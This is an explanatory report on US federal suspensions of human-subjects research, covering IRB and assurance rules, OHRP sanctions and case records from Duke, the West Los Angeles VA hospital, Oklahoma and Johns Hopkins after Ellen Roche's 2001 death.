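# Institution-wide federal suspensions of research after participant deaths

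## How the US government permits research on people and can withdraw permission

An institution-wide suspension is a federal order that stops all, or nearly all, government-funded research on people at one university or hospital, including studies in which nobody has found a fault. US agencies seldom issue one. The best-known cases are Duke University Medical Center in 1999; Johns Hopkins University in 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study; and the New York State Psychiatric Institute from 2023 to 2025, after a participant's suicide. It is less clear how a suspension changes the institution afterwards. It may lead to a stronger internal compliance office (the paid staff who interpret the rules, audit studies and report faults), or it may mostly produce paperwork. Any government that wanted the power to halt work at a company training the most capable AI models would face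 the same uncertainty.

The power to order a halt comes from the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, usually called the Common Rule, which governs research on people that a federal agency conducts or pays for. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other departments and agencies adopted a common text in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). They rewrote it in 2017, and institutions had to follow the new version from January 2019. HHS is considering another revision, with wider exemptions for low-risk research and lighter review of trivial changes to studies, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*.

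### The review board, and one study from application to renewal

An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee, usually inside the institution, that must approve research on people before it starts. The current rule, *Protection of Human Subjects* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires an IRB to have at least five members. These must include at least one member with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not take part in the review.

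Suppose a physician at a university hospital wants money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds medical research, to compare two approved blood-pressure drugs in 300 patients. She writes a protocol, which sets out whom she will enrol, what they will take and which tests they will have. She also writes a consent form. Informed consent means patients agree to take part after learning the purpose, procedures, risks and benefits of the research.

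The physician's study carries more than "minimal risk", which the rule defines as harm or discomfort no greater than people encounter in daily life or a routine examination, so the board must review it at a convened meeting. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour for the study to be approved. Members must find that the design keeps risks low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, that the choice of patients is fair, and that the physician will obtain and document consent. Where relevant, they also check her plans for monitoring safety data and protecting privacy. The board can approve the study, reject it or require changes before approval.

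Once the IRB has reviewed and approved the study, the hospital certifies this to the NIH, and the physician may not begin until the NIH has that certification. Hospital officials can still turn the study down for their own reasons, but they cannot approve a study that the IRB has rejected.

If a researcher wants to make a minor change to an approved study, such as rewording a recruitment letter, the chair or an experienced member of the institutional review board can approve it alone through expedited review. Entire studies can also receive expedited review if they pose no more than minimal risk and fall within categories that HHS publishes. A reviewer working alone can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the convened board can refuse it.

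If one of her patients then collapses for an unforeseen reason and the research may have caused it, the hospital must promptly report the event to the IRB, its own responsible officials, the NIH and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that enforces the rule. The IRB can suspend her study on its own authority, as it can any study that departs from the board's requirements or has brought unexpected serious harm.

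The convened board must review the study again within a year of approval and at least yearly after that, until only data analysis or follow-up through ordinary care remains. Since January 2019, new studies that qualify for expedited review have not needed yearly review unless the IRB decides otherwise. The version of the rule in force during the Duke and Johns Hopkins halts lacked these exceptions, so boards had to review even low-risk studies every year.

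### The assurance

An IRB's approval covers one study, but the federal government's power over the whole institution comes from the assurance, a written promise to follow the Common Rule. Under Section 46.103, federal agencies may conduct or support non-exempt research on people only if the institution has given an assurance. An official authorized to bind the institution signs it. In 1999 large research centres typically held a Multiple Project Assurance. According to HHS's *Assurance Process*, OHRP now accepts only the Federalwide Assurance. OHRP's *Terms of the Federalwide Assurance for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2025) requires institutions to renew it every five years. The terms apply to research for any of the 21 departments and agencies that have adopted the Common Rule or otherwise follow it.

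The promise binds many people who never signed it. These include the institution's officials, the IRBs it relies on, its investigators and all its other employees and agents, according to OHRP's *Compliance Oversight Procedures for Evaluating Institutions* (2009).

This is why a failure in one department can stop work in another. The physician with the blood-pressure trial has no assurance of her own. If her hospital loses its assurance because the IRB neglected its yearly reviews of psychiatric studies, the NIH can no longer support her trial in the ordinary way, even if OHRP has found nothing wrong with it. The same applies to a sleep study funded by the Department of Defense, because section 46.103 requires other agencies to accept a suitable assurance on file with OHRP instead of demanding a separate one. Their research then depends on OHRP's continued approval.

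### Suspension and restriction

OHRP once treated suspending an assurance and restricting it as separate sanctions. A suspension withdrew the office's approval of the assurance, so federally supported research had to stop. A restriction kept the approval in place but attached conditions. These ranged from mild ones, such as quarterly reports or training for IRB members, to severe ones, such as having OHRP staff review every project in advance.

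HHS replaced those procedures in January 2024. The new document, *OHRP's Compliance Oversight Assessments* (HHS, 2024), no longer lists suspension of the assurance as a separate outcome, but it now expressly allows a restriction to require the suspension of all HHS-supported research on people.

| | Restriction, OHRP (2009) | Suspension, OHRP (2009) | Restriction, HHS (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assurance | Keeps OHRP's approval, with limits or conditions | Loses approval until OHRP reinstates it | Stays in place, with limits or conditions |
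| Research that stops | Whatever the terms specify; OHRP may let some or all projects continue | All federally conducted or supported research under the assurance, unless another agency issues its own assurance | Some or all HHS-supported research and, in rare circumstances, research for other agencies that rely on the assurance |
| People already enrolled | May continue in a halted project if that is in their best interests | May continue if that is in their best interests | OHRP may let them continue if the investigator, IRB, institutional official and sponsor find it in their best interests |

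The word "restriction" is therefore a poor guide to how much research stopped, and the terms of the order matter more. A restriction that halts every HHS-supported study is effectively an institution-wide suspension.

Both sets of procedures include the exception for people already enrolled, since a patient who is doing well on an experimental cancer drug could be harmed if the hospital suddenly withdrew it. The exception allows that patient's treatment in the study to continue but doesn't allow the investigator to recruit anyone new. The 2009 wording didn't specify who should judge the patient's interests, whereas HHS's 2024 procedures name four parties, including the study's sponsor.

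The legal basis for suspension was somewhat indirect. Section 46.103(e) of the older Code of Federal Regulations text let a department approve or disapprove an assurance, limit its duration, or "otherwise condition or restrict approval". OHRP cited that section as its authority for all its sanctions, including suspension. The current section 46.103(c) keeps the powers to limit, condition and restrict.

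### From a complaint to a sanction

OHRP opens an investigation when it receives a substantiated complaint or learns of a possible breach some other way. It also evaluates some institutions without a complaint, choosing them by factors such as the volume of their research and their history of reported incidents. HHS explains that in an investigation, the office first writes to the institution, describes the suspected breach and asks the institution to investigate itself and reply with documents. The institution can rebut the allegations in its reply. In rare cases, when participants may be in danger, OHRP demands an immediate stop to research without waiting for this exchange to finish.

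The office may then ask further questions, interview staff or visit the institution. It states its findings in a determination letter, which it posts on its website. It closes the case once it accepts the institution's corrective action plan. The institution or the complainant may ask OHRP's director to reconsider. Because the institution conducts the first inquiry and drafts the remedies, OHRP depends heavily on the competence and honesty of the people it is investigating.

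The possible outcomes under the 2024 procedures run roughly from mild to grave:

1. OHRP finds no breach and takes no action.
2. OHRP finds no breach but recommends improvements, such as better records, which the institution may decline to make.
3. OHRP finds a breach and requires corrective action. Past examples include a second IRB review of studies that the board had approved without making the necessary findings, and more training for investigators.
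4. OHRP restricts the assurance or attaches conditions to it, up to a halt of all the research it covers.
5. OHRP recommends that HHS officials suspend an institution or investigator from specific projects, or remove them permanently.
6. OHRP recommends debarment, which cuts an institution or investigator off from federal funding across the government.

OHRP may also refer a case to another agency, which changes who investigates more than it penalizes anyone. The ranking is only rough, because a restriction that stops a thousand studies does far more damage than removal from one project. Other officials decide on removal and debarment, so a full restriction is the heaviest sanction that OHRP can impose by itself. Scholars of regulation call this kind of ranking an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base and the gravest penalty, which is seldom used, at the tip.

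### The FDA, the NIH and the research that escapes

OHRP's authority mostly depends on federal funding, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates research according to the product being tested. A company testing a new drug must therefore satisfy the FDA's rules on consent and IRB review even if no public money is involved. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which prevents a trial from starting or continuing. It can also disqualify an investigator, who then loses access to experimental products. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) describes holds on all or part of an institution's research under FDA rules. In June 2000 the Secretary of HHS, Donna Shalala, was seeking power for the FDA to fine investigators up to $250,000 and institutions up to $1 million for violations, because the agency had no financial penalties for them, according to HHS's *New Office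 for Human Research Protections Created, Dr. Greg Koski Named Director* (2000).

The NIH exercises its powers through the grants it awards. Section 46.123 of the Common Rule lets the head of a funding agency suspend or end support for a project when an institution has materially failed to comply with the rule, and section 46.124 lets the agency impose extra conditions on a project, or a class of projects, when approving it. OHRP awards no research grants, but it controls the assurance that an institution needs to receive grants for research on people.

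All three bodies can oversee the same study. An NIH-funded trial of a new drug must satisfy both the Common Rule and the FDA's separate regulations, which differ in places. Congress told HHS to harmonize them as far as possible. The FDA proposed a rule to do so in September 2022 but had not finalized it as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Some studies fall outside the authority of both OHRP and the FDA. For example, a private clinic that tests a new talking therapy with a donor's money uses no federal funds and no product that needs FDA approval. The gap is narrower at universities, because an institution can extend its assurance to all its research, whoever pays, which allows OHRP to investigate privately funded work there too. Jeffrey Kahn, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, said in *Shalala takes clinical trials oversight away from NIH, but doubts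 remain* (2000) that most federally funded institutions had done this, but that it was "pretty hard to know" how many had not. Some institutions review such work under their own policies. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Continuing Review of Research* requires continuing review of nonexempt studies that neither the Common Rule nor the FDA covers.

A regulator may be able to investigate a study without being able to stop it. Under OHRP's 2009 procedures as written, suspending an assurance stopped federally conducted or supported research. A drug company's trial at a hospital with a suspended assurance could in principle continue unless the FDA or the hospital intervened.

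The eCFR text exempts some federally funded studies from full review, including much survey research, ordinary classroom research and brief, harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults, though some of these still need a limited IRB check. It does not count journalism, oral history or authorized intelligence operations as research.

### From OPRR to OHRP

OHRP's predecessor, the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), halted research at Duke. OPRR dated from 1972 and was part of the NIH, so it policed research that its own parent agency funded. In June 1999, a panel convened by the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, concluded that this created "both the appearance and the actuality of a conflict of interest", as California Healthline reported in *OPRR*. OPRR's staff told the panel that their policy recommendations had sometimes been changed to suit other divisions of the NIH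 before they reached the Secretary's office.

HHS announced in November 1999 that it would move OPRR out of the NIH and into the Office of the Secretary, to raise its "stature and effectiveness". It announced the new office, OHRP, and its first director, Greg Koski, on 6 June 2000, and HHS's *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2000) made the transfer effective on 18 June. The Institute of Medicine dated the office's creation to June 1999, which must be a slip for June 2000, since the panel made its recommendation in June 1999. OHRP took over the protection of human subjects, while the NIH kept the oversight of laboratory animals, which OPRR had also handled.

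The timing suggests that the move may have been a reaction to OPRR's recent suspensions of research at several prestigious institutions. OHRP told the newsletter IRB Advisor, in *OHRP Looks Back at Its First 20 Years*, that these suspensions had brought the old office under "considerable scrutiny". The 1999 panel had foreseen that the office, which had reliable funding inside the NIH, would be more exposed to budget cuts and political pressure outside it. David Magnus, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that the change would do much for participants. He argued that most of the serious problems arose in the hospitals and universities themselves, and depended on how much time and money their IRBs had.

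## Case records of the suspensions of 1998 to 2000, at Duke and elsewhere

The suspensions that brought OPRR under such scrutiny began in 1998. The records of eight suspensions between then and mid-2000 give little support to the common assumption that federal officials stop a whole institution's research only after someone has died. Participants had died in the study behind one of the suspensions, but they had advanced skin cancer, and a consultant found nothing unusual in the number of deaths. Most of the other institutions were suspended over how their IRBs worked. Boards met without enough members or did inadequate yearly reviews, and some institutions were slow to fix faults that OPRR had already pointed out.

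### The Inspector General's warning of June 1998

Pressure on OPRR rose in June 1998, when the HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published *Institutional Review Boards* (1998). Staff of the Inspector General, June Gibbs Brown, had gathered information from about 75 IRBs, visited six academic health centres and sat in on board meetings. She concluded that the effectiveness of IRBs was "in jeopardy".

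The main problem was workload. At the centres her staff visited, the number of new studies needing review had risen by an average of 42% in five years, while staff and budgets at many boards had stayed the same. In a typical recent meeting of about two and a half hours, the board had to deal with 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 changes to approved studies and 21 reports of adverse events among participants, or less than two minutes per item. Yearly reviews of existing studies often came last. One member said he read the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if nobody had.

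Brown's staff had not audited any individual board, and she did not claim that researchers were harming participants on a wide scale. Even so, the Association of American Medical Colleges and another professional body told her that some of her wording was alarmist.

She also criticized OPRR for relying almost entirely on assurances, which most of the IRB staff her team spoke to saw as paperwork that did not affect their work. She rated OPRR's site visits more highly, and some were the most thorough reviews of IRBs her staff had found, but the office had made only one between April 1997 and May 1998. Congress held a hearing on her findings on 11 June. The advocacy group Public Citizen was blunter in its statement that day, *Thousands of Human Experimental Subjects at Risk* (1998), which referred to a "dangerous lack of on-site inspections".

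OPRR then became much more active. Between June 1998 and March 2000 it investigated 10 institutions on site and reviewed documents from more than 140 others, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000). It required seven institutions to suspend some or all of their federally funded research. Over roughly the same period, the FDA's routine inspections of IRBs rose from 213 to 336 a year.

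Brown saw the increase as a response to her warning. OPRR's compliance chief, Michael Carome, denied any change of policy and told Duke's student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, that "there are always investigations under our office". His denial is hard to reconcile with the rise from one site visit in 14 months to ten in 22. But Brown's warning can't have prompted all of OPRR's actions, because its longest-running case, at a veterans' hospital in Los Angeles, dated from 1993.

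### Duke University Medical Center, 1999

Duke's troubles started with a routine visit to its IRB in December 1998. OPRR found 20 deficiencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rescinds Suspension of Research at Duke*. The Duke Chronicle described the main ones:

- The board sometimes met without a quorum, kept inconsistent records, and had different numbers of members voting on different studies.
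- It could not show how it had followed the required steps when it reviewed research on children.
- Duke's director and assistant director of grants and contracts both sat on the board, which gave them a conflict of interest.
- The board did not carry out "substantive and meaningful continuing review" of studies under way.
- Duke had one board for a volume of research that, in OPRR's view, needed more than one.

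OPRR asked Duke for a corrective action plan by 1 February 1999. It found the first reply unsatisfactory and the second, in April, no better. On 10 May, Carome wrote to Ralph Snyderman, Duke's chancellor for health affairs, and ordered the medical center to stop enrolling new participants in federally supported research. The usual exception applied to people already enrolled. Carome called the "scope and pace" of Duke's corrections inadequate and wrote that the lack of progress suggested "a failure of leadership".

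Many of the outstanding problems concerned IRB support staff. According to Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center Acts to Strengthen Procedures for Human Subject Studies*, Duke had no full-time IRB administrator and too few other staff, and it had not yet set up a second board or produced an acceptable training plan. OPRR therefore demanded a larger internal compliance office as well as better minutes.

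The order covered only federally funded research, but Snyderman also chose to stop enrolment in new privately funded projects. In all, the halt disrupted about 2,000 studies. James Jollis, a cardiologist, had to send a patient with chest pains home on the first day of an experimental treatment.

Duke maintained that the suspension was "not due to improper care of research participants". Snyderman and the medical school's dean, Edward Holmes, told the faculty that OPRR's visit had turned up no evidence that the IRB's procedures had put anyone at risk. Duke had an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the reasons OPRR's officials gave, which all concerned procedure and delay. But a board that doesn't properly review ongoing studies is badly placed to know whether participants are being harmed, so the absence of known injuries was only modestly reassuring.

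A 12-person task force drew up a new plan within days. On Thursday 13 May Duke's leaders took it to OPRR's offices in Maryland and submitted a revised version that afternoon. OPRR reinstated the assurance the next day, as Carome's letter in Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center to Resume Research Studies* confirms. He said the plan had needed "minimal changes".

After the suspension ended, about one study in seven, 274 in all, stayed on hold until a Duke ethics committee had reviewed it again. Under a new restriction on its assurance, Duke had to train its research staff, reorganize its boards and send OPRR quarterly progress reports. It also had to have its second IRB in place by 1 June.

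Opinions differed on whether OPRR had needed to suspend Duke's research. Bert Spilker, of the drug industry's trade association, thought OPRR could have settled the matter without a suspension. Redford Williams, a Duke psychiatry professor who had turned away a volunteer, thought Duke should have moved faster but wished OPRR had first given it a clear ultimatum. OPRR's director, Gary Ellis, blamed Duke's "enduring unresponsiveness", and Snyderman conceded that "we should have done it faster". The timing supports Ellis, since Duke produced an acceptable plan within four days of the suspension after months of correspondence had failed to yield one. This does not prove that participants became safer.

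OPRR suspended research at Rush-Presbyterian Medical Center in Chicago for five days in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). The Duke Chronicle overlooked that case when it called Duke the first major academic research institution to receive such a suspension.

### The West Los Angeles veterans' hospital

OPRR had imposed a harsher sanction on the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in West Los Angeles in March 1999, after trying for nearly six years to get the hospital to reform. In *Testimony on Suspension of Medical Research*, Puglisi (1999), an OPRR division director, traced the case to a 1993 complaint about consent in schizophrenia research. OPRR found consent forms that did not fully describe the risks of the research or how researchers would change and withdraw patients' medication.

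In July 1994 OPRR ordered corrections and restricted the hospital's assurance, requiring it to file quarterly progress reports. It also told the hospital to set up a data and safety monitoring board to watch results for signs of harm in psychiatric research where the investigators were the patients' own doctors. A visit in January 1995 revealed more faults, and in 1997 the hospital sent no progress reports. OPRR later read the minutes of nine IRB meetings from mid-1998 and found that the IRB had approved research without a valid quorum at seven of them. The hospital still had not settled procedures for the monitoring board. OPRR deactivated the assurance on 22 March 1999.

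Puglisi cited no death, but there were signs of problems worse than bad paperwork. The Los Angeles Times reported violations in the hospital's cardiology research, which the hospital had never reported to OPRR. Carome said the violations "would reflect serious noncompliance" with federal rules.

OPRR's order stopped new enrolment in HHS-supported studies. The VA went further and suspended the hospital's whole research programme, including research on animals, because OPRR had withdrawn the assurance, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Financial and Administrative Controls in the Research Program* (2000).

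Estimates of the number of studies affected varied widely. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Suspends Research at VA Hospital in L.A* (1999) put it at 500, while a VA spokeswoman quoted in Rayl's *Research Suspended at Los Angeles VA Center* estimated 1,200. Rayl's *Research Slowly Resuming at L.A. VA Center*, written after the recovery had begun, gives more detailed and probably more reliable figures of 352 studies on people and 322 laboratory and animal studies.

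To resume HHS-supported work, the hospital could have OPRR check each study's protocol and consent form or, with OPRR's approval, use another institution's IRB. The VA allowed the hospital's own IRBs to restart on 19 April, less than a month after the sanction. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged this premature in *VA Research* (2000). The hospital still had no approved written procedures, and its new boards relied on untrained staff. The hospital did not approve procedures for the monitoring board, or hire staff for it, until February 2000, more than five years after OPRR's order.

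### Illinois, Colorado, Virginia and Alabama

Four of the later cases involved universities whose IRBs also reviewed research for a nearby VA hospital. When regulators acted against the university, the hospital had to stop its research too. GAO found that these hospitals and VA headquarters generally knew nothing about the investigations until regulators imposed sanctions. The VA hospitals in Richmond, Virginia, and Birmingham, Alabama, responded by setting up their own IRBs.

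GAO described the faults at these universities and West Los Angeles together. They included failures to obtain informed consent, poor or late yearly reviews, and inadequate written procedures. Because of the consent failures, people may have joined studies without knowing what they had agreed to.

OPRR restricted the University of Illinois at Chicago's assurance on 27 August 1999. Lynda Brodsky, a whistle-blower who ran the campus office for protecting research participants, had already raised concerns inside the university. The university's president went through a chronology of her allegations and reports, beginning in spring 1997, with the University of Illinois Board of Trustees (1999). Outside funding for research on the campus had meanwhile grown from $39 million in 1995 to $56 million in 1998. An internal compliance office can evidently find problems without having the power to get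 them fixed. OPRR's successor, OHRP, lifted the restriction in July 2000, after the university recruited a nationally known expert to rebuild its IRBs.

The halt in Colorado was partly voluntary. On 13 September 1999 the FDA suspended certain studies at six research institutions that shared an IRB at the University of Colorado. OPRR wrote to the university on 22 September about the board's failings, and the university itself then stopped research on people at all six.

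The FDA sent Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) a warning letter several months before OPRR restricted the university's assurance on 17 December 1999. The full suspension came on 11 January 2000. The university attributed it to administrative faults in the IRB and denied any improper care of participants (VCU News, *OPRR approves VCU's revised MPA*). The case, which involved the father of a research participant, also raised a question about privacy in family studies that especially worried geneticists, according to Amber's *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront*. Carome accepted the university's corrective plans on 31 January, but the remaining restrictions lasted until December (VCU News, 2000).

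OPRR restricted the University of Alabama at Birmingham's assurance on 19 January 2000. GAO called this a restriction, but Black, in *Research and Human Subjects*, counted Birmingham among the institutions that had temporarily lost their authority to do research on people. Reports of the period often used "restriction" and "suspension" loosely.

### Oklahoma, where participants had died

Of these cases, the halt at the University of Oklahoma's medical college in Tulsa most closely resembles what people usually imagine as a sanction after a death. The university was testing a melanoma vaccine on patients seriously ill with the cancer. After other researchers raised concerns about incomplete paperwork, the university hired consultants, who found poor quality control in making the vaccine and inadequate monitoring of patients. They recommended stopping treatment immediately.

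The university ended the trial in March 2000 but handled the aftermath badly, according to News On 6's *University research suspended after government raises patient concerns* (2000). Researchers told patients that the vaccine had run out. Nobody passed the consultants' findings to the IRB, although the dean believed that somebody had.

OHRP, which had replaced OPRR that month, wrote to the university on 29 June. The Cancer Letter (2000), a trade newsletter, said the letter described failings in patient protection over 17 pages. The newsletter also reported that the government had suspended about 75 studies, but that figure seems to combine two decisions. According to News On 6's *Task force recommendations out* (2000), regulators stopped enrolment in five government-sponsored studies, and the university stopped it in 70 others.

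The university's consultants later counted 41 deaths among the 92 people who had received the vaccine. They attributed 37 to melanoma, one to a stroke and three to unknown causes, according to News On 6's *Cancer trial report issued* (2000). Survival was within the normal range for the disease. The same consultants had recommended closing the trial, so they had no obvious reason to play down its dangers. The suspension was a response to the risk to patients from a badly run trial and a review board that OHRP accused of repeated violations.

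OHRP let the five studies resume in mid-July, on condition that an IRB in Oklahoma City reviewed them. The melanoma trial stayed closed. By 21 July the dean, the research director and the IRB's chairman had resigned or retired, and the university had begun dismissal proceedings against the lead researcher, Michael McGee. A university task force proposed a central compliance office whose director would report to the university's attorneys and internal auditor. Staff would have an anonymous hotline and could lose their jobs for failing to report wrongdoing. None of the other cases produced a response aimed so directly at internal compliance, though in July 2000 this one was still only a proposal.

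The table leaves a cell blank where the record is unclear.

| Institution | Date and authority | Trigger | Deaths | Research halted | Duration | Conditions for resuming | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-Presbyterian, Chicago | 1998, OPRR | | | | Five days | | Los Angeles Times |
| West Los Angeles veterans' hospital | 22 March 1999, OPRR; then the VA | Faults uncorrected since 1994 | None cited by OPRR | OPRR: new enrolment in HHS-supported studies. VA: all research | IRBs restarted 19 April 1999; re-review of all studies complete by February 2000 | OPRR review of each study, or use of another institution's IRB | Puglisi; GAO |
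| Illinois-Chicago | 27 August 1999, OPRR | Faults in IRB review and consent | | New enrolment in almost all studies | Restriction lifted 18 July 2000 | Improved system for protecting participants | GAO |
| Colorado, six institutions | 13 September 1999, FDA; then the university, after OPRR's letter of 22 September | IRB's failure to follow the rules | | FDA: certain studies. University: all research on people | | | GAO |
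| Virginia Commonwealth | Restricted 17 December 1999, suspended 11 January 2000, OPRR | Administrative faults in the IRB | None cited by the university | All research on people | 20 days; restrictions until December 2000 | Corrective plans acceptable to OPRR | GAO; VCU News |
| Alabama-Birmingham | 19 January 2000, OPRR | Faults in IRB review and consent | | | | | GAO |
| Oklahoma at Tulsa | 29 June 2000, OHRP | Unsafe conduct of a vaccine trial | 41 of 92 patients, mostly from melanoma | Five government-sponsored studies; the university stopped 70 more | About two weeks | Review by an IRB in Oklahoma City | News On 6; News On 6 |

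Totals for the period differ because the sources counted different things. The Inspector General counted seven full and partial suspensions that OPRR required up to March 2000. The Institute of Medicine counted nearly a dozen academic institutions with restricted or suspended assurances, which is a broader category, and its count extended into the following year.

### A death that did not stop a university's research

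Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in September 1999 after a gene-therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania set off an overwhelming immune reaction, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Under the microscope* (2002). His was the most famous research death of the period. The FDA halted the trials run by the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, but no federal agency stopped all of the university's research on people.

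In March 2000 the FDA and the NIH announced that sponsors of gene-transfer trials would have to submit their safety-monitoring plans to the FDA. The Inspector General pointed out that this would not affect most other trials with serious risks, and urged both agencies to take similar steps for those trials.

The halt at Duke was far wider than the one at Pennsylvania, although officials cited no injury at Duke. The difference is partly justified, because regulators can deal with a dangerous trial by stopping that trial, but if a board has been approving research without a quorum, every study it approved is in doubt. The FDA, unlike OPRR, also had no assurance to withdraw.

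### How later retellings confused the chronology

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, merged this period with a later one in his 2023 review of *From Oversight to Overkill*, a book about IRBs. In his version, a patient at Johns Hopkins died in 1998 while testing an asthma treatment, members of Congress then pressed Ellis to get tougher, and Ellis shut down every study at the university.

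An online post, *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, quotes the passage and corrects the order of events. Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer at Johns Hopkins and not a patient, died in June 2001, a year after Ellis had left his post and OHRP had replaced OPRR. OHRP's director, Greg Koski, suspended the university's research that July.

OPRR came under pressure in 1998 because the Inspector General had found that IRBs were overworked and inspections were rare. Alexander is right that OPRR became more aggressive under this pressure, but wrong about what caused it. By the time Roche died, federal regulators had already halted research at Duke, West Los Angeles and several other institutions, mostly because of faults in how their IRBs operated.

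## Case record of Johns Hopkins, suspended in 2001 after a volunteer died

The suspension at Johns Hopkins, unlike the one at Duke, followed a death. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died on 2 June 2001 after taking part in an NIH-funded asthma experiment. OHRP inspected the university in mid-July, suspended its assurance on 19 July and reinstated it, with restrictions, on 22 July. Only 7 of the 31 numbered items in OHRP's suspension letter concerned the asthma experiment. The other 24 dealt with how Hopkins's IRBs handled research in general, and many of them resembled the findings at Duke.

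### The asthma experiment

Alkis Togias, the lead researcher, wanted to know how healthy lungs resist the airway narrowing seen in asthma, and in particular how a deep breath relaxes the airways. Volunteers first inhaled rising doses of methacholine, a drug that narrows the airways, as a screening test. Later they would inhale either hexamethonium, which blocks some of the nerve signals to the lungs, or salt water for comparison. If deep breaths worked less well after hexamethonium, nerves probably played a part in the lungs' defences. The study offered the volunteers no medical benefit.

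Hexamethonium was once a common medicine. Doctors prescribed it in tablets for high blood pressure in the 1940s, and the FDA later withdrew its approval, according to News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* (2001). Edward Miller, dean of the medical school, said in PBS's *Research Halt* that the drug left the market in 1972 because better ones had replaced it, not because of complications. The FDA had never approved it for inhalation.

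When the FDA (2001) inspected Togias's work, it found that the first volunteer inhaled hexamethonium on 23 April 2001 and had a persistent cough from 25 April until 3 May. OHRP (2001) added in its letter of 19 July that she was short of breath, that her lung function fell, and that the symptoms lasted eight days. The researchers did not promptly report any of this to the IRB. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, a later review article, the investigator dismissed the symptoms as a cold.

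A second volunteer inhaled the drug and had no symptoms. Roche, a technician at Hopkins's asthma and allergy centre, was the third. *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics* (Gitlin, 2002) reports that she received her dose on 4 May and entered intensive care on 9 May.

OHRP said it was "particularly concerned" that the researchers had given the drug to "additional subjects" before the first volunteer recovered. If the FDA's and Gitlin's dates are right, her cough stopped the day before Roche inhaled the drug, so this criticism may apply only to the second volunteer. That makes little difference to the case against the researchers, because the IRB knew nothing about the first volunteer's illness and so had no chance to pause the study before Roche's dose.

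Two days after her dose, Roche had a fever, flu-like symptoms and inflammation in her right lung, according to California Healthline's *Asthma Research Death at Johns Hopkins Under Investigation*. Her organs began to fail, and she died within a month. Hopkins's internal investigators concluded that her death was "most likely the result of participation in the hexamethonium phase", and OHRP agreed. But Miller said on television the day after the federal suspension that Hopkins did not yet understand how Roche had died. By then the university had accepted responsibility and suspended ten of Togias's projects.

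### The 31 items

OHRP inspected Hopkins from 16 to 18 July. Five OHRP staff, three outside consultants and an FDA representative interviewed the chairs of all three Hopkins IRBs and 21 other members. They also read the files of more than 60 studies and listened to tapes of two board meetings. They handed over their findings on 19 July.

| Items | Subject | Main findings | Connection with Roche's death |
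|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | The asthma study | Poor search for evidence of lung damage, a laboratory chemical, unapproved changes, a misleading consent form, an unreported illness | Close, though the effect of the unapproved changes is unknown |
| 8–12 | "Major findings" on the IRBs | Most studies never discussed at a full meeting, missing minutes, too little information for decisions | Item 8 describes how the asthma study won approval |
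| 13–28 | "Additional findings" on the IRBs | Conflicts of interest, hard-to-read consent forms, too few boards and staff, gaps in written procedures | Mostly indirect; item 28, on reporting unexpected harm, is closer |
| 29–31 | Guidance | Fuller records of decisions | None apparent |

The first and most damaging item about the asthma study was that neither the researchers nor the IRB that approved it, at Hopkins's Bayview Medical Center, had obtained published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage before the study began. OHRP called these reports "readily available" through MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, as well as other databases and recent textbooks. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* gives a somewhat more favorable account, in which the researchers checked PubMed and one current textbook, found no warning in either, and missed the warnings in other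 databases and older books. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because PubMed is largely a tool for searching MEDLINE. In both, a more thorough search would have revealed the danger.

Togias relied mainly on a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco, as evidence that the drug was safe, but that evidence was weaker than he knew. According to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins*, university officials disclosed after Roche's death that two volunteers in the study had become ill after inhaling hexamethonium, one of them "seriously", and that the researchers had not reported it, so no IRB could have learned of the illnesses from the published paper.

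Miller pointed out that 20 volunteers at four institutions had received the drug in earlier lung studies. Even if none of them had been seriously harmed, that would have been weak evidence of safety, because a drug that seriously harms one person in ten has about a 12% chance of seriously harming none of 20 people.

The hexamethonium came from a chemical supplier, Fluka, and was labeled for laboratory use only and "not for drug, household, or other uses". The Bayview board did not learn this until Roche was in hospital. It had also approved the study without enough information about the chemical's purity or how the researchers would prepare it.

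The researchers then departed from the plan the board had approved. They replaced the salt water in the hexamethonium solution with distilled water, and from the second volunteer onwards they added sodium bicarbonate to make it less acidic. The FDA found no record of how much they added. The researchers also skipped a test for bacterial toxins that the protocol required before each dose, and changed the device that delivered the mist. Roche therefore inhaled something different from what the board had approved, though OHRP did not say that any of these changes had harmed her.

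Roche's consent form called hexamethonium a "medication" and did not mention that inhaling it was experimental or might damage her lungs. With this information, she might have refused the drug.

Across the whole review system, most new studies that needed review at a full meeting were never discussed at one, and nearly all the yearly reviews had the same defect. The boards at the School of Medicine had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings, going back to October 2000. OHRP thought those boards had too much research to oversee and too few staff, much as OPRR had thought at Duke. It also worried that IRB chairs and members did not know the federal rules in enough detail.

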